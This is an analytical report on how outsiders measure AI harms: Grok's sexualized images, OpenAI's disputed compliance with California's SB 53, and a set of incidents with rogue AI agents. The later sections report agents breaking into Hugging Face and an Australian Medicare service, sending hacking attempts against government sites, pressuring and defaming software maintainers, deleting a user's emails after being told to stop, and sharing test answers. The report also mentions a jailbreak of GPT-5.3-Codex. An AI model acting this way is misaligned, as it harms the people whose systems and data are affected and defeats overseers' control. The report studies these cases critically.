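AI Forensics found a rate less than a third of CCDH's, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its model flagged 2% of the images, about 400, as showing someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, most of them not in minimal attire. Bouchaud checked these by hand and identified 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample. At that rate, 4.6 million images would include about 6,900 like these. The earlier period may explain part of the gap, and CCDH also counted boys and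 sexual poses.

CCDH's figure of 23,000 images is a central estimate, and there is a real chance that the true number is lower. Some later accounts present it as more certain. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), for example, refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. CCDH also did not use a legal definition, so courts would have to decide which images were criminal. Even at the lower rate from AI Forensics, Grok would have produced thousands of sexualized images of children in less than two weeks.

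### Consent, original photos and private use

None of the three groups could measure consent. Engadget points out that CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its total includes both altered photos of real people and images that Grok made from text alone. Some users may also have asked for pictures of themselves. Nobody knows how many of the images showed a real person who had not agreed, although the headline of heise online's *Analyses* refers to two to three million "deepfakes".

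Indirect evidence suggests that consent was uncommon. AI Forensics also collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, at least a quarter of which were image requests. About 95% of the posts were replies, and in 97.5% of those, the person addressing Grok had not written the original post. If the image requests followed the same pattern, most came from someone other than the person who had posted the photo, though the poster is not always the person in it.

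The groups did not systematically compare Grok's images with the originals either. If someone in a beach photo was already wearing a bikini and Grok changed only the background, a classifier given only the result would count that image along with one in which Grok had removed a schoolgirl's clothes.

Investigators also cannot tell from the number of images how many people were depicted. About 8,500 users requested the 20,000 images in AI Forensics' sample, and many requests could concern the same victim. The Times compared Grok's output with that of the deepfake site MrDeepFakes, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak. Grok's total was far larger but included many pictures of people in swimwear, so the two totals do not measure equal harm.

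Bouchaud used what was publicly available on 2 January, so images that users or X had already removed were also missing. CCDH found that 29% of the sexualized images of children in its sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even after a post was removed, its image could remain available at its direct web address.

People could also make images privately on Grok's website and app, where the restrictions were looser than on its public X account. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes an analysis of two thousand user conversations with Grok. The overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, and some of it showed people who appeared to be minors. The group reported this material to French regulators. These conversations show what the app could produce, but those that researchers can obtain may be very different from the rest, so they cannot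 be used to estimate all private use.

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) reports still more extreme images, including topless pictures of girls, on a dark web forum. The foundation, a British organization that works to stop child sexual abuse online, relied on users' statements that Grok had made the images, which is fairly weak evidence. But if the users were telling the truth, a sample of posts on X would have missed these images.

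### How X responded

At the start of January, Grok's account posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). A chatbot can write an apology for any user who asks for one, so the post was not good evidence of what the company knew or planned.

Musk at first denied the problem, according to heise online. On 3 January he warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. On 9 January (8 January according to the Times), X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers. AI Forensics found that verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. On 14 January X said it would no longer let anyone prompt the account for images of real people in revealing clothing.

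When AI Forensics measured the account's output again on 13 and 14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%. This comparison is more reliable than either figure alone, because a classifier that is somewhat too strict or too lenient distorts both figures in the same direction. The number of sexualized images must have fallen even more steeply, since the subscriber limit had also greatly reduced how many images Grok posted.

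The cause of the fall is less certain. AI Forensics took it as a sign that X had put some safeguards in place. The second restriction is unlikely to explain most of the fall, because the measurement ended on the day of that restriction. Earlier, unannounced filters may have caused it, or users may have lost interest.

The restrictions also had gaps. The Times found that Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The website and app continued to make sexual images in private. In June, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit material still on Grok's platform.

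### Investigations without a verdict

French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, after two members of parliament took up the matter. The British media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January, the day AI Forensics published its first results. By the time CCDH and the Times published their estimates, X had imposed both restrictions, Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok, and British and Californian authorities had opened investigations. Individual examples publicized by victims and reporters were apparently enough to prompt these actions, since the estimates of millions of images came after all of them.

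Ofcom opened its formal investigation into X on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). British law requires X to assess the risk of illegal content before making significant changes to its service, and to take appropriate steps to keep users from seeing such content. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A count of images can help show that the risk was serious, but to establish a breach Ofcom must also examine what X knew and did. Musk responded that the UK wanted to suppress free speech, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026).

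The investigation concerns X, so it leaves out much of what people did with Grok elsewhere. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom says current law limits what it can do about standalone chatbots. In July, Jess Asato, a member of parliament, asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

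On 14 October Ofcom said it was moving on to decide whether X had met its duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom had found that some users who had not verified their age could see pornography on X. X then changed its systems, and Ofcom narrowed the rest of the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints. Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), still listed the case as open after that update.

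Six days later Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told members of parliament that the regulator had at first understood little about Grok's part in the episode. "Until we got into the investigation, we did not know," he said, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Outsiders had estimated the number of images within weeks, but they could not demand the internal records that would explain how X and xAI had let Grok make them.

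On 8 January, the European Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. It is investigating whether X met its duty under the Digital Services Act to assess and reduce the risks of its service. Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them assessed Grok. One had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle could compare X's own reports with later events without an image classifier, and this comparison is more directly relevant to X's legal duty than the number of images is.

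The Commission had not announced a result by 3 December. It had fined X €120 million in late 2025 for other breaches, including misleading blue checkmarks. In September 2026 the US Justice Department backed X's attempt to have that fine annulled (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools began to apply in the first week of December, though Vergnolle questions whether new rules will help if the Commission does not enforce the existing ones.

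California's attorney general opened an investigation of xAI on 14 January. Vergnolle also cites a complaint against the company for allegedly failing to implement "industry-standard guardrails". As of early December 2026, no regulator in the EU, the UK or the US appears to have fined X or xAI over the images.

### When investigators write the prompts

The News International also cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualized images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. Reporters can establish this by prompting the chatbot themselves. Such a test shows that a safeguard can fail, but the failure rate depends on the prompts the testers write, and reporters can infer little from the result about how often other people make such requests.

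A dispute about Russian propaganda shows how much prompts can affect results. The Pravda network is a group of websites that spread pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the network in 33% of their answers. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported in the Harvard Misinformation Review that the four chatbots they tested repeated false claims in only 5% of answers and referred to the network's sites in 8%.

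NewsGuard started with 15 false claims that the network was known to spread. It tested each claim with a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Alyukov and colleagues objected that two-thirds of the prompts pushed the chatbot towards the falsehood. They also found that references to Pravda sites clustered around topics that reliable outlets had barely covered. A chatbot that searches the web may find little else on those topics.

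Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim in 5% of its answers to neutral questions and in 45% of its answers to the two other kinds of prompt. A test with equal numbers of all three would give a rate of about 32%, while a test of the same chatbot with only neutral questions would give 5%. The two groups also tested different sets of chatbots and scored the answers differently, so the prompts may not account for the whole gap.

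The lower figure is probably closer to what someone asking in good faith would see, though most people never ask about these claims. NewsGuard's figure is more relevant to deliberate misuse, because a propagandist would write leading prompts too.

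## OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex and California's safety law

An investigator may be able to check whether an AI developer keeps its safety promises just by comparing them with what the developer publishes when it releases a model. Such promises used to be voluntary, and a developer that broke one mostly risked embarrassment. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, changed that when it took effect in January 2026. Within six weeks, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law.

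### What SB 53 requires

The law places its main duties on developers that build the most powerful models and have at least $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), these are risks of incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The developer must follow its framework and may not make misleading statements about its compliance. It must also publish a report on each new model by the day of its release.

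The developer largely decides what to promise in its framework, and it can change the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, the watchdog group that accused OpenAI, considers this a very low minimum standard.

A developer violates SB 53 simply by failing to follow its own framework, and the penalty can reach $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. Only the attorney general can sue, so an outside group can only publish its findings and ask the attorney general to investigate. The neighbors of xAI's turbines, by contrast, could go to court when regulators declined to act. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on the most advanced models, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

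### The Midas Project's argument

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. On 5 February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes this as a precaution. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests, so OpenAI could not rule out that it had High capability.

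The Midas Project's argument has four steps:

1. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity.
2. For models at that level, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning against the model itself acting harmfully, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work.
3. OpenAI does not appear to have put those safeguards in place before deploying the model.
4. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its framework, so OpenAI broke the law.

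OpenAI's documents support the first and third steps. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it monitored the model's internal use only after the fact, which cannot stop harm as it happens. It wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, the document in which the company justifies its safeguards. In its reply to Nolan, OpenAI did not dispute that the framework was binding.

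The dispute is therefore about the second step. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. In the system card, it had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability comes with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

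### Testing both readings against the text

The rule is in a table. One of the safeguards it lists for High cybersecurity capability is "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when OpenAI uses a model in a "large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy. The phrase OpenAI relies on, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", is in the next column, which describes two risks. Attackers could launch many more cyberattacks, and a model with long-range autonomy could get around the controls OpenAI uses to contain and monitor it.

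OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework. Staff are supposed to choose safeguards by first identifying how the associated risk could plausibly arise in a particular deployment. If the second risk arises only with autonomy, a model without autonomy does not need protection against it. The safeguards column is also headed "guidelines", which suggests some room for judgment.

But OpenAI did put conditions in that column. The misalignment rule applies to large-scale internal deployment, and the misuse rule above it applies to external deployment. OpenAI could have added a condition on autonomy in the same way.

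A second table, on long-range autonomy, proposes requiring a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any of the three areas. Read literally, this requirement would cover GPT-5.3-Codex regardless of its autonomy. If it covers only autonomous models, the cybersecurity rule adds little, because this requirement already covers the case OpenAI says that rule was for. The table describes these responses as "potential", so this is not decisive.

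A third passage in the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that can show a model is safe from misalignment. This suggests a better defense than the one OpenAI gave. OpenAI could have argued that the model met the requirement because it lacked autonomy, rather than that the requirement didn't apply. It would still have had to make that case in a Safeguards Report, with evidence.

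The evidence was thin. OpenAI wrote that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes tasks on a computer's command line. A spokesperson said internal experts had confirmed the result. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

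Other results in the system card do not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in OpenAI's sense, but they do not rule it out. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated cyberattacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers found it still making progress on hard problems after tens of hours. But it failed two of the hardest simulations and solved none of the challenges in an outside company's test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, but it did not take the same precaution with autonomy.

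Interpretations of the framework from before the dispute are useful evidence because the readers had no side to take. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary from April 2025, says that the High cybersecurity level "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. This matches the Midas Project's reading, though with some doubt. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote in February that the text did not look ambiguous to him. But Encode had sponsored SB 53, and OpenAI had subpoenaed both Encode and the Midas Project in 2025, so neither group was neutral.

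On balance, the text supports the Midas Project, but it does not quite establish a breach, because the rule concerns large-scale use inside OpenAI, not the public release. The system card confirms that staff were using the model and describes a large monitoring system covering internal use of Codex, but it does not show how widely staff used this model. The framework's main text does not define "large-scale".

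If OpenAI did break the rule, an honest misreading might not be much of a defense. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a company makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but it doesn't excuse failing to follow a framework on those grounds.

### What happened to the complaint

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. As of early December 2026, the office does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the complaint.

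Outsiders cannot easily find out more. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which might help settle what OpenAI did. But SB 53 exempts these summaries and reports of serious incidents from California's public records law, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters. The records requests that worked well in investigating xAI's turbines will therefore not work here. From January 2027 the state must publish an annual report on serious incidents, but the law firm ZwillGen explains that it will include only anonymized and aggregated information.

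OpenAI promised in the system card to clarify its intended meaning in future versions of the framework. Six months later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI was still promising to "evolve" the framework. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* still linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which states that it is now the company's framework for the purposes of SB 53. Its middle tier for cyberattack capability repeats the old definition of High almost word for word, but neither the tiers nor the section on mitigations ties that level to misalignment safeguards. In the mitigations section, OpenAI promises to take appropriate measures to reduce risks to "acceptable levels", and a breach of that promise would be much harder to detect.

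OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for the looser wording, since the new document also has to satisfy European rules. It also said that the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI (2026)). But it could now argue that the disputed rule is company policy rather than a legal obligation, and a law that punishes developers for breaking specific promises gives them a reason to make vaguer ones.

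Comparing versions of a document is easy to automate, but a web page can change without the policy changing. ConductAtlas (2026), an automated tracker of company documents, recorded an update to the new framework on 11 August, when only the page's list of related articles had changed. The tracker rated the change as low severity, but counting its alerts would still overstate the number of policy changes.

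### Google's late report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on significant new models, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul it had signed commitments to be open about how it manages risks. Google said there was no report because the release was experimental, but within days it had opened the model to users of its free app. It published a short report on 16 April and a fuller one on 28 April.

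That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was honoring them.

The complaint against Google needed less interpretation than the one against OpenAI, because anyone could see the delay by comparing the dates of the model's release and its report. It was arguable whether the delay breached the Seoul commitments, which set no deadline for reports on individual models. A late report does not mean the testing was late, and Google said it had tested the model before release. A similar delay could now violate SB 53, which sets a deadline.

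### Scoring companies on what they disclose

A complaint about one model cannot show how a company compares with the rest of the industry. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, tried to make that comparison. It turned the eight commitments from 2023 into a detailed rubric and scored the 16 companies that had signed up, using only what they had made public.

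The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept the promise. The company may have excellent security that it prefers not to describe, partly to avoid helping thieves. A company can also earn points by describing a safeguard that works badly. The scores measure disclosure and are a much weaker guide to how safely a company behaves. OpenAI's first place is weak evidence against the Midas Project's complaint, because a company can have the highest average across many promises and still have broken one.

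The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex is unusually detailed but has the same limitation. OpenAI reports that, in a deliberately difficult test, its monitor caught about 78% of the dangerous user prompts, and about 37% of the prompts it flagged were dangerous. Readers can't rerun the test or check how experts labeled the prompts. The 37% figure would also differ in ordinary use, where dangerous prompts are presumably much rarer.

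Britain's AI Security Institute, which had special access for testing, took about 10 hours to develop a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards, that worked across a range of prohibited requests. OpenAI still concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable, partly because it expected to detect users who succeeded. It based that judgment on an internal report and published only a summary, leaving out details that could help attackers. Outsiders can use the published text to establish that a report is missing or late, that a promise has changed, or that two statements conflict. They would need the internal report and access to the model to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

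### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, California's AI safety law, in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it called for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring while a company is still training and testing a model. A month earlier, two of OpenAI's own models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, an incident that SB 53 did not cover (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

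Some people suspected a commercial motive. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, the head of an AI software company, argues that the extra costs could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI had made a similar point in 2025, when it warned the governor that large firms can absorb compliance costs more easily than young ones.

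Three days before its appeal, OpenAI announced that it was already doing much of this monitoring, and estimated that it added about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitored. The amendment would make rivals pay for monitoring that OpenAI had already chosen to do. But SB 53's main duties do not apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue, so the smallest startups would be exempt unless the state lowered that threshold. Kimura also accepts that the protections may be necessary, and OpenAI could want its competitors to be both safer and slower.

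The motive matters less to outside investigators than what companies would have to publish. Monitoring during training happens entirely inside the company, so if the amended law required monitoring but kept the results confidential, the Midas Project would have no more published information to work from than it did in February.

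## AI agents that act against instructions

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as running code or using websites. Sometimes it does things that its user or developer has forbidden. The developer's logs are usually the best record of this, but outside investigators can't read them. Investigators rely on what users post when an agent misbehaves and on the traces that agents leave on other people's websites.

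### Collecting complaints on X

The Loss of Control Observatory collects users' posts. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it with funding from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes its method and first results.

Scheming here means the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, in which an AI system conceals what it is doing and has goals that differ from what its user or developer wants. Laboratory tests had already produced such behavior, but critics found the tests artificial, and a model may act differently when it recognizes a test. The observatory therefore looks for cases in ordinary use. It counts an incident as "scheming-related" if it involves either concealment or misaligned goals. For example, one agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while ignoring repeated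 commands to stop, which counts even if the agent hid nothing.

The evidence consists of transcripts of exchanges with AI systems, which users share as screenshots or links. Links are harder to fake, but screenshots can show agents working outside a chat window. The researchers searched X for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or shock, and included an image or a chat link. A cheap AI model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, removed the clearly irrelevant posts. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9.

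A score of 5 requires clear evidence of behavior that looks misaligned or covert, and an ordinary mistake must be the less plausible explanation. The evidence may still be partial, or the behavior may be minor. The researchers merged posts about the same event and left out incidents that the model had classified as experiments.

| Stage, October 2025 to March 2026 | Number | Share of previous stage |
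|---|---|---|
| Posts matching the search | 3,391,950 | – |
| Posts left after automatic screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 | 0.5% |
| Distinct incidents | 698 | 78% |

The paper's abstract describes the 183,420 posts as transcripts, but a post needed only an image or a link to be included, so many may have contained no transcript.

### What a test on 52 posts can support

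To choose a model for the scoring, two experts scored 52 posts by hand, and nine AI models then scored the same posts three times each. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement counts as the square of the difference in points, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest agreement with the experts' consensus of any model, at 0.77.

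This makes the model look more reliable than a human expert, but the comparison favors the model. The consensus was mostly an average of two people's scores, which is steadier than either person's scores alone. The researchers also picked the best of nine models and reported its result on the same posts they had used to pick it.

The test suggests that the model applies the scoring guide roughly as two experts would, but it can't show how many of the 698 incidents are genuine. Only about one screened post in 200 scored 5 or more, so even a tiny rate of false alarms would distort the count. If the model wrongly gave 5 or more to one in 500 of the posts that should have scored lower, about 370 of the 895 would be false. A test on 52 posts cannot detect an error rate that small, because even if the model had made no such mistake in the test, its true rate could have been as high as about 6%.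 The 52 posts were also not a random sample, because the researchers had made sure to include examples of each behavior.

Small scoring errors also matter because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, the threshold for inclusion. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. A model that consistently scored incidents one point too high could still do well on the kappa test, but correcting its scores would leave only 182 incidents. The researchers mainly read the highest-scoring incidents and those involving particular types of behavior. Checking 200 incidents chosen at random would have let them estimate the share of genuine ones to within about 7 percentage points.

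### Did misbehavior really rise fivefold?

The observatory found 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, a 4.9-fold increase. Statistical tests show that day-to-day variation is extremely unlikely to explain the increase, but they don't identify its cause.

An increase in posting alone seems unlikely to explain the rise in incidents. Incidents grew almost three times as fast as posts that passed the first screening, which rose 1.7-fold over the same period. Posts combining a mention of AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold.

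That weakens the explanation but does not rule it out, because well-documented posts can score higher under the scoring guide. A post that makes a claim with no supporting evidence scores at most 2. If developers started more often attaching clear screenshots of what their agents had done, more posts would have reached 5 even if the agents' behavior had not changed.

Growth in the use of agents probably matters more. OpenClaw, a free program for running personal agents, came out in November 2025, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released models better suited to agent work before the period ended. If people used agents five times as much in March as in October, the count could have risen fivefold without any agent becoming less obedient. Users would still have lost files, but the rise would not mean that newer models are more inclined to scheme. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that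 their method cannot separate these explanations, since they do not know how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

Faked screenshots affect the size of the count more than its growth. If a fifth of the incidents in each month were fake, removing them would still leave a ratio of 4.9. Fakes could explain the whole rise only if they made up nearly all of the last month's 254 additional incidents, which is hard to believe.

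Ordinary errors are a bigger problem, because they increase as people use agents more. The scoring model is instructed to assume an error when in doubt, but errors can be hard to distinguish from scheming. An agent that reports saving a file it never saved may be deceiving its user or may have lost track of what it did. In one of the most damaging cases, a coding agent deleted a system containing two and a half years of students' work. The researchers concede that agents misunderstanding their instructions might explain such cases better than scheming.

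### July's record

The observatory logged 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). By 9 August the total was 1,664. These appear to be the latest figures the observatory had published by early December.

In the 30 days to 7 August the observatory recorded 11.3 incidents a day, a record but only 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. Headlines that cases had nearly doubled in a month were true but misleading, because June's rate was only about 5 a day, roughly half of March's, and July's rise mostly made up for that earlier fall. People probably used agents much more in the summer than in March, so recorded incidents probably fell relative to use. The count alone is not enough to tell whether agents had become better behaved per task, users had become less likely to report incidents, or the observatory was catching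 a smaller share.

The true number of incidents is almost certainly higher. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) notes that software developers posted most of this year's cases. Employees bound by confidentiality may not post about incidents, and people who use agents outside the software industry may post elsewhere or not recognize what they have seen. The researchers have so far searched only X, which charges for bulk access to its posts, and they expect to find more cases on Reddit and GitHub.

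The observatory has another gap because its rules exclude experiments. Under a strict reading, they would leave out some of the most serious incidents of 2026, which began as tests and then affected real organizations.

### Traces on other people's websites

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, looks for evidence that does not depend on a user noticing anything. Some public web services open a page for a visitor and record the request. Agents with restricted internet access have used these services to reach pages indirectly, leaving records that outsiders can search.

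*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 30,000 scans on urlquery.net that may have come from AI agents, with the evidence graded as higher or moderate confidence. It reports that agents used the service in complex ways from 6 March 2026, with possible earlier activity going back to November 2025. The agents also tried to hack three providers of public data. The paper links "at least some" of the activity to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI.

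A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described two more failed attempts. In one, on 17 June, agents looking for school statistics sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, including a rudimentary attempt to get past its normal filters, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026). Transluce told the department 100 days later, on 25 September. A spokesperson said a review had found no evidence of an impact on services.

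There is strong evidence that software made these requests, because a third party recorded them at the time. The evidence that the software was an AI agent is fairly good, since the statistics it was searching for appeared to match a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google test of how well AI systems search the web. But developers can test their own agents on another company's questions, so the match does not identify the operator. Transluce said it did "not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI", although the tactics were consistent with earlier activity that others had attributed to the company.

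Volunteers working with Transluce have published further cases, and Transluce's *Incident Investigations* labels two of them "Model and operator unknown". In one, agents apparently used public web services to analyze a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner to answer a question from a well-known AI test. The other is a series of searches through historical newspapers, and agents were only possibly involved. A third case involves named models, including Grok 4.5 and several from the Chinese developers of MiniMax and GLM, that tried to get around website restrictions during tests, but the volunteers did not establish that any succeeded.

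*Rogue AI Agents Hacked a Government Website* (Aleinikov, 2026), a personal blog post, misreported the three attempts in Transluce's first report as three successful hacks.

Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that nothing serious happened. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), who work at a security firm, spent 48 hours investigating related activity using only public data. They report in *Rogue Agents Investigation* that agents did get into some staging environments (versions of a website that its owner uses for testing). Some records had disappeared or become inaccessible, so they could not rule out that agents had seen sensitive data. Only the website owners might be able to determine that from their logs.

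### Who noticed first

Four incidents from 2026 show how differently such cases come to light.

| Incident | Month | Who apparently noticed first | How the public learned whose agent it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a matplotlib maintainer | February | The victim | The agent's owner came forward |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | July | The victim | OpenAI announced it |
| AISI's test agents | July | AISI, or a maintainer who refused the code | AISI announced it |
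| Services Australia | June | OpenAI | OpenAI told the government |

An AI agent submitted code to Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. When Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. Shambaugh documented the incident on his blog. The observatory picked it up from X and gave it 8 out of 9, its highest score. The agent's owner later shared its standing instructions, which did not call for anything like the post. This suggests the agent was not following orders, though the evidence comes from the owner, who had the most reason to say so.

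Hugging Face noticed a surge of activity on its systems in mid-July, which ThePrint puts at more than 17,000 separate actions by OpenAI's agents. ProjectDiscovery's *Oh My Rogue Agent* reports that Hugging Face announced an attack by an autonomous agent, and OpenAI then said the agent was its own. The agent had been looking for the answers to the test it had escaped from. OpenAI may have noticed the problem before announcing it, so the order of the announcements does not prove who knew first. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports that independent research groups later found that hundreds of OpenAI agents had taken part.

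The third case began inside AISI, the institute that funds the observatory. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a system used to test agents' hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they then found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations, across 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI does not say whether the maintainer refused it before the staff noticed the unusual data. If so, the maintainer noticed a problem first, but could not have known that the contributor was a government's test agent.

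Because AISI ran the tests and kept complete logs, it could calculate a rate, which nobody can do from posts on X. Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 in which AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 in which it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and errors in some of the instructions made the task seem impossible by legitimate means. AISI is also unsure how far the agents understood that their actions were real.

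The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, dates the Australian case to 18 June. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reportedly got past repeated blocks and into nonpublic parts of a Medicare statistics service. Australian officials said the agent had read nonpublic files and written files to an internal server, but they knew of no access to personal Medicare information. OpenAI notified the government. This is the only one of the four cases that the developer appears to have been first to report, and it is unclear how long OpenAI took to do so.

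This case is easy to confuse with one of Transluce's. Two or three days later, agents targeted another public body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and Majid and colleagues found a message from an agent seeking the institute's prescription data. The two cases may stem from the same task, but they involved different websites.

Outside investigators were not first in any of the four cases, but they did better with activity that nobody had announced. In early September, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. The wiki activity dated from May and June, more than two months before the report. Volunteers then kept finding more such sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Although these discoveries came late, they showed that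 the problem had begun well before the attack on Hugging Face.

### What companies and governments did next

AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. It has since begun restricting internet access in its hacking tests and building monitoring that can block an agent during a test. It is also auditing past tests for similar behavior and plans an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

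AI developers also searched their records and, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to several organizations' systems, according to CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service.

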